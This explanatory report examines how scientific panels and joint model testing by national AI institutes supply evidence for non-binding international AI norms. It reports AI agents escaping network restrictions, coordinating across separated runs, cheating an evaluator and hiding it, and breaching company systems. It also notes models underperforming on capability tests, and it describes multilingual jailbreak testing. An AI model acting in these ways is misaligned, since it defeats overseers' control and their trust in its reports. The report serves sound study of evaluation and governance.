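# Joint technical risk assessment as an input to non-binding international AI norms

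## What soft law is and what a risk assessment can add to it

Soft law refers to international texts that states or companies accept without legal obligation, such as declarations, principles, codes of conduct and technical guidance. Most international agreements between governments on artificial intelligence take this form. In a technical risk assessment, scientists and engineers estimate what an AI system can do or cause, how likely and how severe the harm is, and how certain those estimates are. Governments began to combine the two in 2023, when those attending the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a shared scientific report on the most capable systems. The idea is that an unenforceable text will have more influence, and fit the technology better, if its drafters work from evidence that many countries accept.

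### Five kinds of text, none of them binding

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, define soft law as non-binding norms, codes, principles, standards or guidelines that lack the enforceable character of hard law. Their definition is broad enough to include an insurer's conditions of cover, or a rule that researchers must follow sound ethical principles before they can publish. In May 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on the codification of international law, settled on a narrower, provisional definition. The committee's chair, Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, described it as covering a written agreement among states, international organisations or both that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law.

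The committee included "as such" because a text of this sort can still have legal consequences. Some members pointed out that it may serve as evidence of how states read an earlier treaty, and it can bind a participant under that participant's domestic law. Whether a text is binding depends on the participants' common intention, not on its title. The drafters treat an express "not legally binding" clause as normally sufficient proof of that intention, though other provisions in the same text can contradict it. They also excluded private entities, so a promise by an AI company falls outside the Commission's project, although Wallach and colleagues count it as soft law.

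A declaration is a statement of shared aims that governments endorse together. The New Delhi Declaration came out of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, comprising 90 countries (including the United States, China and Russia), the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration's wording is mild, and in six places the participants "take note" of a voluntary charter, platform or playbook.

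Principles are general standards of conduct. Governments first agreed principles for AI in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 member states that works largely through research and recommendations. The document sets out five principles, covering inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations for national policy. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, governments that adhere to it make a political commitment and are expected to try to carry it out.

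Company commitments are promises that developers make about their own behaviour. A leading example is the Frontier AI Safety Framework, in which a developer specifies the protective measures it will take once its models reach a stated level of capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. In a code of conduct, governments write the rules and companies choose whether to follow them. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems through its Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, companies have also been able to file voluntary reports under the same process on how they manage risk.

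Specialists write technical guidance for other specialists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links public AI institutes from ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. By the time it met in Seoul in July 2026, it had completed its first best-practice document, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises third-party evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, and adjust prompts, tools and settings so that tests show what a model can do at its best (known as elicitation).

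Wider agreement seems to come with less technical detail. Ninety-two governments and organisations endorsed a declaration that contains no tests or thresholds, while a group of ten agreed on inference settings and scoring criteria. These are only two cases, but anyone trying to put a technical finding into a global text should expect the same difficulty.

### What states gain and what they give up

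States choose soft law largely because it is easy. According to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), by K4DD, a British research service on development and diplomacy, non-binding arrangements are quicker to adopt than binding ones and carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance, which attracts more participants and makes later changes simpler.

The OECD's work on AI shows how quickly soft law can be written and revised. Its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group in May 2018, the group met four times, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on AI in May 2019. When generative AI made the definition of an "AI system" look dated, the committee approved a new one on 16 October 2023 and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. A broader revision in May 2024 added language on misinformation and on the ability to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. Bengio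 and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

Non-binding declarations are also easy to join. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations backed the declaration. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, and the ministry's list has 92.

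A state can ignore the New Delhi Declaration without breaking any legal duty, and no institution has the power to penalise it. Fortune judged the summit big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". Wallach and colleagues concede that some states dismiss soft law as weak, and they would themselves prefer a treaty. But they argue that governance cannot wait for one, and that soft law lets states try out commitments before formalising them. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948 without binding force. It shows that soft law can succeed, but it is weaker evidence of how soft law usually fares, because it is about the most successful precedent they could have picked.

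Enforcement would not fix every weakness, because many of these texts are also vague. Under the OECD's safety principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Two governments can both accept that principle and still disagree about whether any given model meets it. Applying it requires an estimate of the model's risk, which risk assessors can provide, and a decision about how much risk is too much.

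### The parts of an assessment

The glossary that Bengio and colleagues use defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Assessors estimate risk in stages, and the misuse of AI to make a biological weapon is a useful example.

Assessors start with the hazard, meaning an event or activity that could cause harm, in this case a person without training trying to make and release a pathogen. They then measure the model's capability, which is what it can do to help bring about that event, and how well, under specified conditions. For example, they check whether it gives correct help with the hard laboratory steps or only what a textbook would. Next they assess exposure, which covers who can use the model and what could prevent them from causing harm. A company that serves its model online can vet users and close accounts, whereas anyone may download an open-weight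 model, one whose trained parameters are public. Exposure also depends on controls outside the model, such as those on the sale of reagents. From hazard, capability and exposure, the assessors estimate likelihood, the chance that somebody tries and succeeds, and consider it alongside severity, the amount of damage a success would do. They also have to state their uncertainty at every stage.

An example with invented numbers shows how the pieces combine. Suppose that 20 people a year with access to a model attempt such an attack, that 1 in 100 would succeed without the model and 3 in 100 with it, and that each success harms 500 people. Expected harm rises from 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 100 people a year to 20 × 0.03 × 500 = 300. The difference of 200 is the marginal risk, the part that the model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If the tests can only place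 the success rate with the model somewhere between 1 and 10 in 100, the marginal risk could be anywhere from zero to 900 people a year. A government would learn more from the width of that range than from its midpoint.

Real assessments seldom produce such figures. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, although no test had shown that they would. There are good reasons to take such uncertainty seriously, since a test that finds no danger is weak evidence of low risk. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, some have underperformed in experiments that measured their abilities,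 and evaluators with little time or access miss flaws.

Even a good risk estimate has to be compared with a threshold to decide whether a model is acceptable. Setting that threshold is a judgement about values that no laboratory can make on a country's behalf. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating the decisions developers make before release about how much risk to accept. This leaves room for drafters to give assessors a limit to measure against, as well as to use the assessors' estimates.

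### Three kinds of evidence

One way to produce an assessment is to synthesise published research. The *International AI Safety Report* does this for general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which assesses AI outside the military domain. The UN describes the panel's analysis as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the *International AI Safety Report* also makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. His holding both roles should help keep the two consistent, but it also makes each a slightly less independent check on the other.

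A synthesis can cover many hazards at once, but it is limited to what the literature already covers. The UN Panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The preliminary report found that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act (United Nations, 2026). Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, and add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Soft law has an advantage here, because a government that acts on provisional findings through a text it can revise in weeks has less to lose from being wrong. It is unclear how much the Panel's findings will influence governments. The Panel presents them at the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance, where the co-chairs write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*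 notes that this summary has less political weight because states do not negotiate it.

New tests are more direct. An evaluation, a structured test of a model or system, can answer a specific question about a named model, and members of the Network have run some jointly. The weakness is that test results may not reflect how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so an evaluator who looked only at the benchmarks would have seen almost nothing wrong.

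Harms of that sort appear, if at all, in records of incidents, cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria for describing such a case, so that reports from different countries are compatible while each country responds under its own law. The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the press. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, from synthetic media to child safety and health, and finds that the share of coverage was growing for some, declining for others and intermittent for the rest. Because the data measure press coverage, a theme's share can fall while the harm itself becomes more common.

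In a risk assessment, tests mostly measure capability. Incident records provide evidence of exposure and severity for harms that have already happened, but they support an estimate of likelihood only if someone corrects for unreported cases. Experts who synthesise research can consider both alongside forecasts and identify the gaps, although they have little control over the quality of the underlying studies.

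### What governments have asked of an assessment

In their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (20 November 2024), the Network's members said that an assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The Network was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a name it used until December 2025.

The term "actionable" is the most relevant to norms. The members want assessors to estimate risk against criteria such as tolerance levels or thresholds, so that results lead to proportionate safeguards. They suggest that tolerance levels can be set in advance and illustrated with example scenarios, but they set no thresholds themselves. "Comprehensive" means that assessors should relate findings about a model to the harm that would follow once the system is in wide use, and should also weigh possible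 benefits. Under "multistakeholder", the members ask computer scientists to work with specialists in the relevant risk and, where possible, with people it may affect. "Iterative" assessment takes place at regular intervals during development, before release and afterwards.

The remaining two demands, reproducibility and transparency, are harder to reconcile with security. A reproducible assessment can be replicated and checked by independent evaluators, which requires documented methods, and a transparent one has open methods and results. But a published set of questions about pathogens could help people who want to cause harm, and it could leak into later models' training data and make the test unreliable. The members therefore qualify both demands with "to the extent possible" or similar wording. Canada's institute, in a 2026 contribution that AISI summarises, argues for openness about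 an evaluation's purpose and method alongside "selective disclosure" of dangerous details. Reproducibility is also technically difficult. The results of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, vary with who is on the team, how many rounds they play and which tools the model has.

Limited money and time also constrain the list. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision their work will inform, then begin with lightweight tests that show whether closer study is worthwhile. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the word "comprehensive".

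The joint statement is itself soft law. Under the statement, members' cooperation "may involve" joint risk assessments, and each member keeps the flexibility to conduct, apply and adapt its own. Turning this cooperation into shared evidence, and that evidence into agreed text, takes several steps by different people. Panels pool existing research. Institutes test models where research is lacking, then compare their results, which means checking whether two teams measured the same thing. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Someone has to verify the results and the promises companies attach to them. Countries with few experts need to be included in the work, or they will be asked to sign on trust. Only then can diplomats draft the text and decide how much of the assessors' uncertainty to keep in it.

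## How scientific panels pool existing research

A scientific panel reviews published research rather than running its own experiments. Its members judge how far to trust that research, then set out what governments can rely on and what nobody yet knows. Two international efforts do this for AI, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN Panel. They work quite differently, and anyone who wants to base an agreed text on their findings should know how each one reaches them.

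### A year of work on the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition, by 96 experts, appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Planning for a second edition began the following month and ran until July.

In those months, Bengio and colleagues consulted widely and then made their main decision, which was to narrow the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. They reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN Panel would look at the broader effects. Both reasons are sensible, but a government mainly worried about biased credit scoring will find little help in the 2026 edition.

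Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads ran a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups. This team had full discretion over the content. Governments and international organisations nominated the Expert Advisory Panel, which gave only technical feedback. In *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources identifies the country's nominee as Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. Senior advisers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also commented.

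Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose own models the assessment covers. Companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not, so there is a case for consulting them. The writers took up comments only "where appropriate", which limits the influence of any one company and means that a government's nominee could object to a sentence but not remove it.

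The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February 2026, uses evidence published before December 2025. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a summary of the same title by the think tank BISI. The report describes the evidence as robust for AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for harms that depend on future capabilities. For the years to 2030, it adds four OECD scenarios, which range from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts from work with the Forecasting Research Institute.

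The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute to which Bengio belongs, provided the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Bengio takes ultimate responsibility for the text, but under its disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views, those of any other contributor, or those of the governments that supported it. The disclaimer keeps governments from claiming or disowning particular findings, but it also leaves every finding without any government's acceptance.

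### Three months of work at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as scientific and non-political. Its task is to document where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. Members serve in a personal capacity and, as UN "experts on mission", have promised not to take instructions from any government.

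The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. In his remarks to that meeting, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres gave the panel a few months to settle its methods, form working groups and deliver an assessment. The panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

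The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The looser standard is a large part of how 40 people from 37 countries could finish in three months, but it also means that readers cannot tell which sentences all 40 would defend and which ones a sizeable minority disliked.

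The Panel's remit is non-military, so it left out military AI, autonomous weapons, and the military aspects of malicious use of chemical and biological technology. Its mandate covers an AI model helping a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not the same model helping an army do so.

The Panel's speed shows in some of its references. It cites 386 works, about a quarter as many as Bengio and colleagues, and at least two are a poor fit for the claims they support. For the claim that AI tools have brought gains in schools where teachers were well prepared, it cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops. For the claim that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are still underdeveloped, it cites a paper from 2015. Both claims may well be true, but an outside reviewer would probably have queried the references. The Panel calls the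 report a baseline for wider consultation with external experts, so much of the outside scrutiny comes after publication, whereas Bengio's team had it before.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University object that the Panel asserts its independence without showing how it secures it. They call this a more basic question than anything in the report's contents. The Panel's September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), partly answers it by stating that the UN secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The Panel had already named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) and explained that the staff who help with drafting answer to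 the Panel on content.

Those arrangements protect the members from the UN but do less about the members' own interests. The *Preliminary Report* lists each member's country but not their employer, whereas Bengio and colleagues list an affiliation for nearly every contributor. Listing employers would take the Panel one line per member.

### What the UN Panel found on measurement and governance

The chapter on measurement is the most useful part of the *Preliminary Report* for anyone who hopes to base norms on tests, but its findings are discouraging. Developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly see only the results that developers choose to share. The UN Panel writes that without the kind of independent assessment that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill".

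Tests also become less useful over time. Models can memorise published answers, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions private. Top scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, they rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once leading models all score near the maximum, evaluators can no longer use the test to tell which is more capable.

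AI agents plan and act through software tools with little supervision. The Panel argues that evaluators should test an agent as deployed, including its tools, environment and users, instead of testing the model alone. This seriously complicates international work, because the same model may be on sale in Nairobi and Seoul, but the tools around it, the language and the typical scams will differ.

The Panel describes three responses. Evaluators can build tests that have a model carry out tasks in a changing environment, though these cost much more than question-and-answer tests and few institutions have invested enough to make them. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, which on closed models requires deeper access than outsiders usually get. Developers can also track how systems behave after release, but they have no common standard for analysing usage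 data while protecting privacy.

The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, including binding laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary company commitments. Few have any measure of real-world effect. Some have no measurement tools, and others record only inputs such as money spent or staff trained. The Panel calls the evidence of effectiveness "thin" and warns that governance may become symbolic. Nobody has measured enough to say whether voluntary codes work, and the same is true of many binding rules. The Panel has proposed a separate brief on effectiveness, which would probably help drafters of norms more than another survey of capabilities.

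The Panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, including whether gains on single tasks add up to faster economic growth and how much AI raises the risk that non-state groups deliberately start a pandemic.

Research on the job market shows how much a panel's conclusions can depend on how it reads conflicting studies. American research found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the gap as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. That may be right, but the American figure covers one age group and the Panel gives no matching figure for Denmark, so some of the gap could come from differences in the samples. Bengio and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from similar research. They reported no effect on overall employment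 so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in certain occupations, such as writing.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups organise their work around the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Evidence of harm arrives late because people have to use a system, something has to go wrong, and somebody has to notice before researchers can study it and publish results for a panel to read. Evidence about capabilities arrives sooner because evaluators can test a model on the day they get it.

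A synthesis of evidence on AI capability can be out of date within a year. According to a study that the UN Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of roughly 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 to 2^(12/4) = 8 from one annual report to the next. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would make the factor about 10. These figures show only how quickly evidence on capability becomes outdated, because risk need not grow in step with the length of software tasks.

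Bengio's team tried short updates between editions. The first Key Update, on the implications of advances in capability, came out in October 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) followed in November with nearly the same secretariat. At the same doubling times, a text two months behind the evidence is off by roughly 20 to 50 per cent, which most policymakers could accept. But an update shortens only the writing and review, and it still depends on the relevant studies having been done.

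The UN Panel had issued one thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (21 September 2026), by the time its site listed its autumn publications. The brief covers an incident at OpenAI between May and July, when AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's independent investigation and wider research. It published the brief 26 days after the date of OpenAI's 38-page technical report, 26 August (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

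In the brief, the Panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, gave no probability for a severe loss of control, and offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options instead of recommendations. It marked the text "advance unedited version" and promised updates. The press release, which officials who are short of time will read instead, is less cautious. It states that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a large conclusion to draw mainly from one incident.

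A comparison with the February report shows why a fast track is worth having. In that report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Seven months later, the UN Panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The two statements are compatible because the reports define "loss of control" differently. In February the term meant systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in September it meant that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Somebody did stop the OpenAI agents, so the case did not meet the February definition. Still, a diplomat who quoted the February sentence in late September without the definition would have misled listeners, and a norm on "loss of control" needs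 to specify which definition it uses.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published a proposal to divide the work between a slower, broadly representative UN track and a fast expert track. Something close to that now exists, but the UN body has also worked quickly. It produced an account of the year's most serious incident within weeks, which suggests that a panel's speed depends less on who hosts it than on whether its members may publish without asking governments.

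The two tracks also share people and sources. Bengio works on both, and so do Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who are members of the UN Panel and senior advisers to the Report. The Panel also cites the Report for several central claims, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two is therefore rather weaker evidence for a drafter than two independent confirmations would be.

Some governments are acting without waiting for either track. On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

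### Incident records and what they miss

Incident records could shorten the delay, because they gather cases before anyone writes a study. The UN Panel names two independent collections, one at the OECD and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also cites EU rules that will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. An AI system writes the summaries in the OECD's press monitor, and the OECD warns that the content does not represent its official views.

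The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of the OECD's monitor because much is known about the case from other sources. The monitor has at least three entries on it. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026), dated 21 July, reports that OpenAI's models broke into one company and stole no customer data. A week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (OECD, 2026) reports two models, five platforms and "data exfiltration". By 23 August, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (OECD, 2026) combines the break-in with incidents at Meta and Anthropic.

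Counting the entries would therefore count one break-in three times and, in the last entry, three companies' incidents as one. The summaries also differ on whether data left the platform, perhaps because one covers customer data and another covers data of any kind. All three omit that the activity began in May and that agents in separate runs had been communicating. According to dpa-AFX, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Outsiders know this because OpenAI and METR published it, and press monitoring alone could not have uncovered it.

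Many incidents will never reach the press. Nobody can watch how people use an open-weight model on their own machines, and a company may keep a failed test to itself. Even for harms that do get coverage, the totals are hard to interpret. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* quotes a passage of the Report saying that media reports of harmful incidents involving AI-generated content have increased substantially since 2021, but data on how common the harms are remain limited.

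The UN Panel noted in its September brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is the best argument for pooling incident data, and governments have begun to ask for it. Costa Rica's delegate proposed "interoperable incident reporting" before the 2027 Global Dialogue, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. At a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres called for countries to share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Common forms would help with double counting, but missing cases are a harder problem because companies would have to report incidents that embarrass them.

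### Who sits in which body

The states and experts behind a synthesis are not the same as those behind the joint tests.

| Country | Members of the UN Panel | Nominee among the Report's listed advisers | Member of the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | Yes | No |
| United States | 2 | No | Yes |
| Russia | 1 | No | No |
| India | 1 | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | 0 | Yes | Yes |

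The entries for the UN Panel are individual members, including two Chinese and two Americans, who do not speak for their governments. The United States is not on the list of countries and organisations that nominated the Report's advisers, although many of the Report's writers work at American universities.

China's absence from the Network matters most. If the Network's institutes produce the main joint test results, Chinese members of the UN Panel will have to weigh findings that no Chinese institute helped to produce. China is also promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. That organisation could end up producing competing evidence. Of the three bodies in the table, only the UN Panel so far has Chinese, Russian and American experts as members.

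### Whether the questions are political

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026) argues that the UN Panel is wrong to call itself non-political. The Panel deals with how states should build computing capacity, attract private investment and govern AI, and McNeil argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves a view of what AI is for. McNeil also sees a contradiction in the Panel's criticising the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries while favouring rapid adoption everywhere, which would need investment from those same firms.

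Others also object to definitions and agendas. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the Panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who build them. Some critics instead say experts worry too much about catastrophe. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff protested that a Security Council meeting on existential risk, with Bengio as the only speaker from outside industry and government, ignored jobs and inequality.

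One reply is that a science panel for governments cannot be free of politics and should not try to be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to make those assessments credible. A panel needs the support of both to keep its authority. On this view, the General Assembly may choose the Panel's subjects as long as it does not influence the findings. The Panel has offered to take on new tasks that member states set.

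This reply works for findings, since whether FrontierMath scores rose from 19% to 88% does not depend on who asked. But it does not answer McNeil's point about the choice of questions, and parts of the *Preliminary Report* support him. The Panel calls platforms for dialogue between developers, states and scientists "critical" and a UN-based platform "one promising option". It adds that financing that includes the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help". These are mildly worded policy preferences from a body with a UN secretariat and a mandate not to prescribe. A drafter can use the measurements with some confidence but should treat such passages as advocacy.

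## What the joint testing exercises did and found

Scientific panels can only review tests somebody has already run. Members of the Network have run three sets of tests together and published their methods. All three were mainly attempts to learn how to test models jointly, and the testers' mistakes are often more instructive than the scores.

| | Pilot | Languages exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
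| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four, all anonymous |
| Main material | Maths, reading and a 14-language knowledge test | 699 prompts, in up to ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 hacking tasks |
| Graders | Automatic scoring | One judge model and human annotators | Two judge models and human annotators; automatic scoring for hacking |

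### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that good models probably already scored near the top on two of them. This mattered little because the members wanted to see what happened when three teams ran the same test.

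The three teams got different scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although all of them showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean scores were more than five percentage points apart, even though those two teams used the same eight examples. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, against 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. If a norm had set a pass mark of 90%, the same model would have failed Singapore's test before the correction and passed it afterwards.

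Debugging could not remove the gap between the teams' scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers. The test's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave). The UK gave the model basic instructions and scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time on detailed instructions and scored 82.7. All three scores are correct, but the UK's is closer to what a casual user would see and the US's is closer to the model's best. The teams first had to decide which they wanted to know, and they settled on reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

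Only the US ran the third benchmark, a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US testers had written the reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help with the next exercise.

The members also tried two software platforms, Moonshot (an open-source toolkit that Singapore uses) and Inspect (built by the UK's institute), to find out how well they could work together. The pilot did not separate the effect of the platform from that of each team's settings, so it is not evidence that either platform gives better results. It did lead the members to agree on prompts at the start of the cybersecurity part of the next exercise and to use Inspect throughout. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes'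 *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits these changes with faster review of the results.

### Ten languages

The languages exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold when the user does not write in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the full design. The testers began with 699 English prompts in five harm categories. There were 251 jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its instructions (for example, by revealing a password), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

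The members translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own set-ups. Each institute then graded answers in languages its staff knew. For example, Kenya graded Kiswahili, and Canada graded Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. A separate judge model graded the same answers, and where it disagreed with a person, the institutes kept the person's label.

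The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were relevant and did not enable harm. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Overall, safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though each language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

Jailbreaks produced the largest gaps. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, acceptability fell to about 50% for at least one of the models. Japan's team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Korea's team looked at 127 cases in which the models responded differently in Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29.

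English was not always the safest language, however. On privacy, it trailed the best of the other languages by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Overall acceptability in French was within about one point of English, but the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks. Safeguards against jailbreaks were generally weaker outside English, but this pattern did not hold across all the tests.

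Some of the good scores may also reflect incompetence, since a model that cannot follow a dangerous request will look safe until it improves. Telugu answers often counted as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, so its Cantonese score partly measures its safety in English.

Translation and local law can also change what a prompt tests. In one case the English word "forge" was translated with the neutral Malay word for "copy", which made a suspicious request about handwriting look innocent. The Canadian team graded Cantonese answers under Canadian law. The copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada, so a prompt meant to test piracy asked for nothing illegal. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum,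 an industry body, says more generally that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another.

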